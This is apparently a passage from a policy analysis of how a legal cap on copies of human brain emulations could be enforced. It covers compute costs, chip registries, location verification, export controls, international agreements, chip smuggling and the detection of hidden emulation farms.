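This rough cost estimate assumes an H100-class chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, of which an emulation can use 10 percent, about ten times the efficiency that Feng and colleagues achieved. It also assumes that each chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, costs $40,000, lasts four years and draws 1.5 kilowatts, with electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each chip then costs about $11,000 a year. Nvidia's newer chips are better value, but a several-fold improvement matters little when the estimates of *c* differ by a factor of ten million.

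| FLOP/s per mind | Chips for the arithmetic | Power | Cost per year | Minds per megawatt | Chips to hold the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10 | 15 kilowatts | $110,000 | 67 | 625 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 15 megawatts | $110 million | 0.07 | 100,000 |
| 10²² | 100 million | 150 gigawatts | $1.1 trillion | 0.000007 | 125,000 |

The power and cost columns count only the chips needed for arithmetic. In the first two rows, storing the mind would take more chips than that, unless the program could keep part of it in slower and cheaper memory. The final column uses the roadmap's memory figures and assumes 80 gigabytes per chip.

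At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an emulation would cost about $12.60 an hour if memory is not a problem. A law firm could easily afford one, and the hardware would fit in a small server room, making it harder for an inspector to find. Most of the economic arguments for a copy cap would apply.

At 10¹⁸, one emulated lawyer would cost $110 million a year. Few employers would pay for a second copy, so price would limit ordinary commercial copying long before the law did. A government or a large AI company might still run a few copies for research, or to extract a secret from a stolen mind. At 10²², a single emulation would draw about a third as much power as the United States does on average, so there would be no emulations to regulate until hardware or software improved enormously.

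Measurements from the small cortex model support the middle row. Schöfmann and colleagues' chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike crossed a synapse. A human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. If each carried one spike per second, the chips would draw between 1.3 and 13 megawatts. The real figure would probably be higher, because this estimate leaves out cooling and most of the energy needed to move data between thousands of chips.

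### Whether emulation arrives before or after cheap hardware

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. If *C* is small or *c* is large, only a few copies of the first mind file can run at once. The number would grow as companies built more hardware, giving legislatures time to watch wages and adjust voting rules. If brain scanning were the last obstacle instead, cheap hardware would already exist, and a single successful scan could be turned into thousands of workers within days.

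If the trends that Zanichelli and colleagues describe continued for another twenty years, peak chip speed would rise about 59,000-fold, but memory bandwidth only about 110-fold. A delay would therefore make emulation arrive much more abruptly if arithmetic is the bottleneck than if memory bandwidth is.

The argument has become harder to act on since Eckersley and Sandberg made it in 2014. AI companies have already built very large clusters, which they could switch to emulations once the software existed. Whether today's hardware counts as slow depends on *c*. A Colossus-sized cluster might run ten human-speed copies if *c* is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but only one copy at a thousandth of human speed if *c* is 10²². Bringing human emulation forward would also require much faster progress in neuroscience. Even if that happened, expensive hardware would have a drawback, because only a few governments and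 companies could afford the first emulations.

### How better software weakens a hardware limit

Halving *c* has the same effect on the number of copies as doubling the world's hardware. It is also much harder for a regulator to prevent, since programmers can share a more efficient method as easily as any other file.

Some brain simulations have already achieved large savings of this kind. NVIDIA describes how James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex ran a macaque visual cortex model with 4.13 million neurons on one graphics processor, a task that had previously needed a supercomputer. Their program regenerated connection strengths when neurons fired instead of storing all 24 billion. Feng and colleagues combined a similar method with a more compact index, which cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original in their tests.

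This saving may not carry over to emulations. The connections in these models are drawn at random, and a computer can reproduce them exactly from the same starting number. An emulation program would have to store a person's connections, because they hold that person's memories and skills.

Other methods look more transferable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven programs could cut computing needs by a couple of orders of magnitude, although densely connected and very active networks would benefit less. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of simplified brain models, argues for descriptions that need less computing than simulating every spike. Such descriptions may be good enough for studying a disease, but it is far from clear that they would preserve a person's memories.

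A more radical option is a distilled emulation, a smaller model trained to imitate a full emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that even distilled emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. However, a legal cap that applied only to emulations might not cover a model that merely simulates someone.

Large software gains are not guaranteed. Schöfmann and colleagues note that improvements on their benchmark have largely followed those in hardware. But Sandberg and Bostrom warned that if someone found accurate models whose computing needs grew more slowly than network size, large-scale computing power would probably stop being a limiting factor.

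Suppose a law covers every site with at least 1,000 H100-class chips, and a mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. On the assumptions above, one human-speed copy takes 10,000 chips, so every such copy would be at a covered site. If a new program then reduced *c* a hundredfold, and memory needs also fell, a copy would take 100 chips and an uncovered site could run up to nine. The regulator could cover every human-speed copy again by lowering the threshold to 100 chips, but the law would then also apply to many universities and ordinary businesses that had never run an emulation.

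## Chip registries and licensed data centres

A size threshold works only if the regulator knows who owns the relevant chips and where they are. Chip registries and data-centre licences are meant to provide this information. AI policy researchers have designed both in some detail, mostly to restrict the training of dangerous AI systems or to keep advanced chips out of rival countries. Some of these ideas have already entered US export policy, so there is a little practical experience with them.

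### Why governments can regulate compute

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills a building and draws megawatts of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anybody who has an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Compute is also easier to govern because very few companies can make advanced chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the think tank CSIS, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023.

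How well this argument applies to emulations depends on how much computing power a mind needs. A copy that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would be about as conspicuous as an AI training cluster, but one that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might draw no more power than a small restaurant. A registry also gives only an upper limit on the number of copies, because it records installed computing power and not how operators use it.

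### Following a chip from factory to scrapyard

A chip registry needs a reliable way to identify each chip. *OHGOOD* proposes a non-profit body to coordinate compute governance. Manufacturers would give every AI chip a unique identifier and report it to this body, along with details of the chip. A printed serial number is easy to alter, so a more secure method stores a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The chip can then sign messages with its key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which chip signed them.

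Chips already in use need different treatment from new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that owners declare their existing chips and inspectors then count them. For new chips, the verifier would monitor the fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

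The next entry would be the sale, for which the seller would record the buyer and the address where the chip will operate. However, chip designers often do not sell directly to end users. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. A registry that recorded only the first sale would soon be out of date. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report that Feldgoise co-wrote, therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold. This could be the government, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

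Chips are hardest to track in transit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that remote location checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chips on. US authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters.

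Once the chips are installed, inspectors can compare them with the register. They do not have to examine every chip. Suppose a site has declared 10,000 chips and 1 percent of them are missing. If inspectors pick *n* chips from the register at random and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips, this is 95 percent. Scher and Thiergart would also install cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building between visits. However, sampling from the register cannot reveal undeclared chips.

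Disposal could easily become the weakest stage. An owner who reports a batch of chips as scrapped might sell them or keep using them, so someone has to witness their destruction. If a register holds ten million chips with a four-year working life, owners would retire about 2.5 million a year. Losing track of 1 percent of those would leave 25,000 chips a year unaccounted for. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is enough arithmetic for 2,500 copies, but enough fast memory for only 40. Old chips would use more electricity for the same work, but that might not deter someone running a stolen mind.

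### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry shows where a chip should be. To check where it actually is, a regulator could use "landmark" servers at known locations, a method that AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures the delay. If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

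*v* × *t* / 2

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a signal and receives its reply four milliseconds later. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in southern China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. The true distance is probably under 400 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

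An operator can delay a chip's reply to make it look further away, which invites questions, but cannot make it look closer because no signal travels faster than light. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and often do not reach the inside of a data centre.

The method depends on the chip's secret key. If someone extracts it, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip in China. Even when the key is safe, the location is imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is not enough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using the chip. These limits matter more for a copy cap than for export controls, because a regulator trying to keep chips out of China mainly needs to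 know which country they are in. A company evading a copy cap might move 1,000 chips from its licensed data centre to a warehouse across town, and the signal delay would be much the same.

CSET's researchers assessed five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes signal delay. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare costs. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Inspectors are still needed, because someone has to visit the site when a chip appears to be in the wrong place.

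CSET concludes that a location verification system would have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it thinks the shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS's earlier paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated more optimistically that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Either way, cost seems unlikely to be the deciding factor. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods at first, with a certified third party running the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

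### Licensing data centres

A data-centre licence records a site's chips and also places duties on the site. Which sites need a licence depends mainly on the size threshold. In 2025 MIRI researchers discussed a threshold of roughly 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100 chips. This would exclude most offices and many university departments but cover any site that could do much large-scale AI training.

The same threshold would cover every human-speed copy of an emulation if a mind needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If a mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a site with 999 H100s could stay outside the rule and have enough computing power for 99 copies. It would have room for only one, however, if each copy had to fit entirely in the chips' fast memory. A legislature setting the threshold before anyone had built an emulation would have to guess which of these cases applied.

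The licence would also require the operator to check its customers, much as banks do. Otherwise somebody could rent the chips that the registry had stopped them from buying. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, found that Chinese companies use cloud services to get around chip controls in this way. To enforce a cap on copies, it would not be enough for each provider to check its own customers. Someone could rent 900 chips from each of ten providers and run a few copies at each, and no provider would see the total. The providers would have to report large customers to a shared record, which would reveal a good deal about companies that had nothing to do with emulations.

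Finally, the licence would set security standards and give inspectors a right of entry. In AI policy, the main purpose of security is to protect valuable models and keep the monitoring reliable. A site hosting emulations would also need it to protect the emulated people from being stolen. Inspections need to be unannounced. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, about a current US bill, that "periodic" visits give a site time to move incriminating equipment. A running copy is even easier to hide than equipment, because an operator can pause it in seconds.

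### US export controls and the Chip Security Act

The closest existing precedent is US controls on chip exports, which began in 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with its AI Diffusion Framework. The framework, which the Trump administration later rescinded, capped sales to most countries and offered authorisations to approved data centres. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that large US cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Some authorisations required applicants to be able to show that chips had not left the approved country, and regulators named signal delay as one possible method. But rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes an exemption that let each firm in many countries buy up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, with no national limit, so ten related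 firms could presumably have bought 17,000.

In January 2026 the US administration began to allow conditional sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the conditions include that chip makers verify their customers' identities, show that those customers verify their own customers, certify the physical security of the sites and send chips to an outside laboratory to confirm their performance. These rules already make up a fair part of a registry and licensing system, but they cover only certain exports. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, doubts that anyone can properly verify exporters' promises to deny access to military-linked users. Later guidance extended licensing to some overseas subsidiaries, but former State Department official Chris McGuire warns in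 TheBlaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands* that manufacturers abroad still do not have to check who is ultimately behind a purchase.

Researchers cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimated that the policy could let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by late November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

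Congress is considering a more general rule. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, partly in response to smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad so that officials could detect diversion. The options include signal delay and periodic audits. In its defence of the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund stresses that the text does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder the chip. In July, supporters moved the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Negotiators are expected to release the final defence bill this December.

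The dispute over the Act is largely about whether compliance is technically possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

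Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require cloud firms outside the US that rent out its chips to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. It gave no start date. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older hardware such as the H100 would need another method. Location checks now seem feasible on new chips, but it is much less certain whether they would withstand a government willing to take the chips apart.

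The Act applies only to chips abroad. A company that ran too many copies in Texas would be outside its scope.

### Two designs for an international agreement

Two recent proposals would cover domestic chips as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would move these chips into monitored facilities, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory.

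The draft covers much smaller sites than a 1-megawatt rule would. Its chip article, *Article V Chip Consolidation* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), sets the threshold for a monitored cluster at the equivalent of 16 H100s, because a group below that threshold could complete a banned training run only very slowly. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

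AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Sites that train AI would have to publish basic information about their work and be able to prove what code they were running. Some critics call this oppressive. Astral Codex Ten compares it to US regulation of factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent.

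Plan A is probably the better model for a copy cap. MIRI's draft is meant to stop a dangerous activity almost entirely, so any large unapproved training run is a violation. In Plan A, many companies keep operating under a limit that rises over time, and emulation hosts would be in a similar position. MIRI's draft is more useful for judging how low a threshold might have to be.

Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better AI methods could make their limits less effective. More efficient emulation software would weaken a copy cap in the same way.

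### What would change for emulations

Training rules are based on the total number of operations in a run, whereas a copy cap limits how much runs at once. A cluster too small to finish a banned training run before someone notices might still run an emulation at human speed for years. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and memory is not a constraint, MIRI's 16 chips would be enough for one copy.

Splitting work across sites also affects AI training and emulation differently. Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could secretly cooperate on one training run, which takes a lot of communication between them. Separate emulations do not need to communicate, so a thousand copies could run at a thousand small sites as easily as at one large one. A single emulation is much harder to spread out. If its program updates 1,000 times a second, a signal in optical fibre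 can travel only about 200 kilometres between updates. A program might exploit the fact that some long connections in the brain are slow, but a single emulation would probably still have to run within a fairly small area.

The regulator would also have to decide which chips to register. Existing export controls focus on data-centre AI chips and rate them largely by processing performance, so they could miss a processor whose memory suits emulations. *OHGOOD* makes a reasonable case for including doubtful chips at first, because removing a chip from the register later is easier than finding one that nobody recorded. This caution seems even more justified for emulations, because so little is known about what hardware they will need.

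Plan A mostly exempts consumer hardware because it estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If consumer production were heading for twice its present level, the plan would consider tradable quotas or redesigned chips. Running an emulation might take far less hardware. At 10 percent efficiency, 100 gaming cards with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each could supply the arithmetic for a mind at the low estimate, but holding the mind in memory would take about 2,100 cards with 24 gigabytes each. A regulator could probably ignore gaming cards if memory is the main constraint, but if programmers find a way around it, a register would have to include equipment that millions of people own.

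It is less obvious whether an emulation host should need its own licence, separate from the general one for large data centres. A general licence can be enforced without finding out what a site is running. But the reasons for protecting an emulation are the same whether a site runs one copy or a thousand. A sensible arrangement might require a general licence above a certain size and a host licence for anyone who runs an emulation, on any amount of hardware. The host would have to show that the person consented, report the number of copies and meet a high standard of security. Criminals would not apply for a host licence, but requiring one would make secret hosting an offence in itself, and employees and customers could simply ask whether a host had one.

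### Countries outside the agreement

Hanson warned in 1994 that a ban in one country would leave the technology to another. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition first offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure. If that failed, the coalition could use sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, it would disrupt dangerous AI projects.

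This might work against a small country that imports all its chips. It would be much less effective against China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there, at least on paper. A copy cap without China would therefore leave a large and growing supply of hardware outside the rules, as would one without the United States.

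A country cut off would also keep the chips it already had. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, for example, each have 141 gigabytes of memory and about the same peak speed as an H100. Together they could hold only ten minds at the 10¹⁸ estimate, or about 1,700 at the 10¹⁵ estimate. Ten copies would not noticeably affect wages anywhere, though 1,700 might affect a small profession.

How much an outside country matters depends on the purpose of the cap. Copies in another country cannot vote in a national election or claim its welfare payments unless the law lets them. But their work can easily cross the border. A law firm in London could buy advice from emulated lawyers abroad, and a ban on this would be hard to enforce because a legal opinion looks the same whoever wrote it. A cap could do nothing for a person being copied against their will in a country that refused inspections.

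Governments also seem unlikely to go to the same lengths over emulations. MIRI's draft assumes that the major powers come to see superintelligence as a threat to human survival, which could justify sanctions or even sabotage. Protecting wages and preventing the abuse of copies are serious aims, but governments today still trade with countries where pay is low and labour is forced. A country that hosted emulations freely could earn a lot by selling their work, and some of its best customers might be companies in countries with a cap.

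## Finding hidden emulation farms

Some operators would keep their chips off the register, either because their government had refused to join an agreement or because they wanted to run more copies than the law allowed. An emulation farm here means a site that runs emulations on unregistered compute. The threat from these farms depends on how much hardware is unregistered and how much a working farm needs.

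### Where the chips would come from

At first, the largest source of hardware for hidden farms would be chips bought before registration began. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia alone had shipped four million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Most would be easy to locate. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the US-Chinese Plan A scenario, points out that most AI chips sit in enormous data centres, and that customer records from Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest.

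Any old chips that stayed missing would soon make up a tiny share of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued and the register caught every new chip, a missing 1.5 percent would shrink to about 0.04 percent in three years. But the missing chips would still work, and their shrinking share would not help anyone whose stolen mind was running on them.

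Smuggling could keep adding to the hidden stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is hardware that matches one H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic.) The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

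Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for allegations that may be wrong, then scales it up to include undetected diversion. It guesses that 25 percent of diversion comes to light, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives an estimate of 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and their likely sales, gives a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about trade that nobody has observed.

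Smugglers use simple methods. CNAS (2025) describes some who used shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds the same route in four US prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. Insiders can also help. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 advanced servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If each server had the usual eight chips, together they had enough fast memory for about six emulated minds at the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimate.

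These figures may overstate what a farm could obtain under a worldwide register, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, whereas a farm's supplier would be breaking the law at both the chips' origin and their destination. But a farm might need very few chips. The cases in Epoch AI's database range from about 80,000 chips down to six, which a college student handled.

A secret chip factory is less plausible, because only a few factories in the world can make advanced AI chips. A known factory could more easily understate its output. Every factory discards some faulty chips, so a factory that made a million chips a year could divert 50,000 of them by overstating its failure rate by five percentage points. Inspectors could guard against this by counting the discards and comparing the factory's reported output with its purchases of high-speed memory.

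Consumer devices are plentiful but hard to combine. Astral Codex Ten notes that communication delays and limited memory make small chips much less useful than their speed suggests, and that the largest decentralised AI training run reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips. An emulation spread across home computers would have a similar problem, because the machines would have to exchange spikes over ordinary internet connections. A farm could put about 2,100 gaming cards in one building, enough to hold a mind at the low estimate, but they would draw most of a megawatt. Hijacked home computers would become a serious source of computing power for emulations only if a whole mind fitted on one of them.

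### How many copies could run on what remains

Plan A contains the most detailed estimate of how much compute a determined government could hide. The AI Futures Project, which developed the plan, assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Introducing Plan A* uses a figure of 1.5 percent. The group says it is still very uncertain about covert projects.

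In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Inspectors would have to look for the other 1 percent in many more places, though it is not necessarily hidden. All these estimates assume that the United States enforces the plan competently. Today's export controls, which lack a full register, have apparently let about 3 percent through to China alone.

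Converting such shares into numbers of copies requires an estimate of the world total. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. Growth of 3.3-fold would bring it to roughly 70 million now. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, of which emulations can use 10 percent. A mind takes 50 terabytes at the lower estimate and 8,000 terabytes at the higher one.

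| Unregistered share | H100-equivalents | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s: arithmetic | Copies at 10¹⁵: fast memory | Copies at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s: arithmetic | Copies at 10¹⁸: fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 70,000 | 7,000 | 112 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.5 percent | 1.05 million | 105,000 | 1,680 | 105 | 10 |

The lower number in each pair is the limit unless programmers find a way to use slower memory. If each copy needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, hidden copies would be too few to affect wages, though holding even ten of them prisoner would still matter. If each needs 10¹⁵, there could be 105,000 copies, equal to about 8 percent of the number of lawyers in the United States. Even if memory limited the number to 1,680, those copies could in principle do as much work as the 105,000 by running about 60 times faster.

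These results are based on today's hardware, but human emulation is probably decades away. If the world's stock of compute were ten times larger by then, the same percentages would support ten times as many copies. A register that missed a constant share of compute would therefore protect individual people less well each year.

### Why copies are easier to hide than AI training

Plan A can tolerate some missing compute because a hidden AI project would have to compete with much larger visible ones. *Introducing Plan A* says that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the plan aims to finish its work before then. Hidden emulations don't allow the same tolerance, because a copy on stolen hardware can do a person's work, or be abused as a person can, as soon as it starts running.

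A raid would also do less damage to an emulation farm than to an AI training run. Investigators who find the thousands of linked chips training an AI model may stop the whole run. Separate emulations need not communicate, so an owner with 1,000 copies could put ten in each of 100 buildings, and a raid on one building would shut down 1 percent of the operation.

Splitting a farm across many sites also has drawbacks for its owner. A hundred buildings involve a hundred leases or hosts, more deliveries and more people who might talk, and a careless supplier could lead investigators from one site to the next. An owner would probably split a farm only enough to keep each site inconspicuous.

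A hidden farm needs at least enough hardware to run one mind. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is between ten and 625 H100s, depending on whether the mind has to fit in fast memory. If it needs 10¹⁸, that is at least 10,000 H100s, so even a farm running one mind would be a large industrial site. The minimum will fall as chips and software improve. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements between distrustful countries would stop working. Emulations could reach that point sooner if a mind takes little compute to run, because a hidden farm needs only enough hardware for one.

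### What each method could find

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to detect. Supply-chain accounting compares what factories made and importers bought with what inspectors can find. For example, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 there. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a good lead, but it does not prove diversion or show where the missing chips are. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, adds that the company's ownership is opaque and may have ties to China.

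Accounting is much worse at detecting small losses by many owners. If a register of 70 million chips were accurate to 0.1 percent, 70,000 could be missing and their absence could look like clerical errors. Trade records sometimes reveal small consignments. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, which at $40,000 a chip is an average of fewer than seven chips per shipment. But these were a tiny part of a trade worth billions.

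Electricity records could reveal a site even without any information about its chips. Ten chips draw about 15 kilowatts, as much as a dozen American homes, and would hardly stand out at a business address. At full power, 625 chips would draw about 0.9 megawatts, which might look odd for a warehouse. A 15-megawatt farm would need a grid connection that the utility had to plan for. The owner could hide this demand by generating power on site or by putting the farm inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity.

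Nearly all that electricity becomes heat. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites measure the ground in squares about 100 metres across. Spread over one such square, the heat from ten chips amounts to 1.5 watts per square metre, which would be too little to distinguish from the sun's heating of the ground. The 625-chip site would add about 94 watts per square metre, and the 15-megawatt site 1,500, more than full sunlight. Aircraft and drones can detect smaller sources, but investigators must first decide where to fly them. The law may also restrict these searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), after federal agents had used a thermal imager to look for cannabis lamps, the Supreme Court ruled that scanning a home in this way generally requires a warrant.

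Ordinary satellite pictures can show construction and cooling equipment, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them only as a supplement to stronger methods. Public information has large gaps even where owners are not trying to hide their facilities. A systematic search of public data for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found more than 500 AI supercomputers, an estimated 10 to 20 percent of those in existence.

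For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They warn that the results depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If each person who knows about a farm has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 64 percent with 50 such people and about 6 percent with three. Rewards for informants would help, but a small farm with a few loyal staff could stay hidden for a long time.

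The table gives rough estimates of how these methods would perform against farms of three sizes. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months, so it would not cover the two smaller farms.

| Method | 10 chips, 15 kilowatts | 625 chips, 0.9 megawatts | 10,000 chips, 15 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain accounting | Rarely | Perhaps, if the chips came from one owner | Probably |
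| Electricity records | Very unlikely | Perhaps, if the load does not fit the declared business | Probably, unless the farm has its own power or a good cover |
| Heat measured from orbit | No | Unlikely | Probably |
| Informants | Only if one of a few people talks | Perhaps | Probably, given the staff and suppliers involved |

Investigators might have more success looking for the dealers who supply the chips. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier transactions, so a smuggler's arrest may expose sales that nobody noticed at the time. The supplier's messages could reveal even a ten-chip farm that no sensor had detected.

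### What a cheat could earn

A cap that works holds wages above the cost of hardware, so an illegal copy earns its owner the difference. Let *w* be the yearly income from one copy, *d* the yearly cost of running it in hiding, *T* the number of years the owner expects to run it, *q* the chance of getting caught in that time, and *F* the loss if that happens, including fines and confiscated hardware. If an arrest comes only at the end, cheating pays when

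*T* × (*w* − *d*) > *q* × *F*

Hidden hardware is expensive because smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At double the price, the ten chips for a copy at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about $210,000 a year, up from $110,000. A copy that earned $60,000 a year would lose money, but one that earned $300,000 as a specialist lawyer would make a profit of $90,000 a year, or $360,000 over four years. If the chance of getting caught were 25 percent, a loss of $1.44 million per copy if caught would remove the incentive. Confiscating the chips, which cost $800,000 new, would account for part of that loss.

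Cheaper hardware makes deterrence harder. If chip and electricity costs fell to a tenth of these levels, the same lawyer would earn the owner about $1.1 million over four years, and the penalty needed to deter the owner would rise to about $4.5 million. The confiscated chips would be worth at most $80,000. If the chance of getting caught were 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $22 million per copy. Few farm owners could pay that, so the law would probably have to rely on prison.

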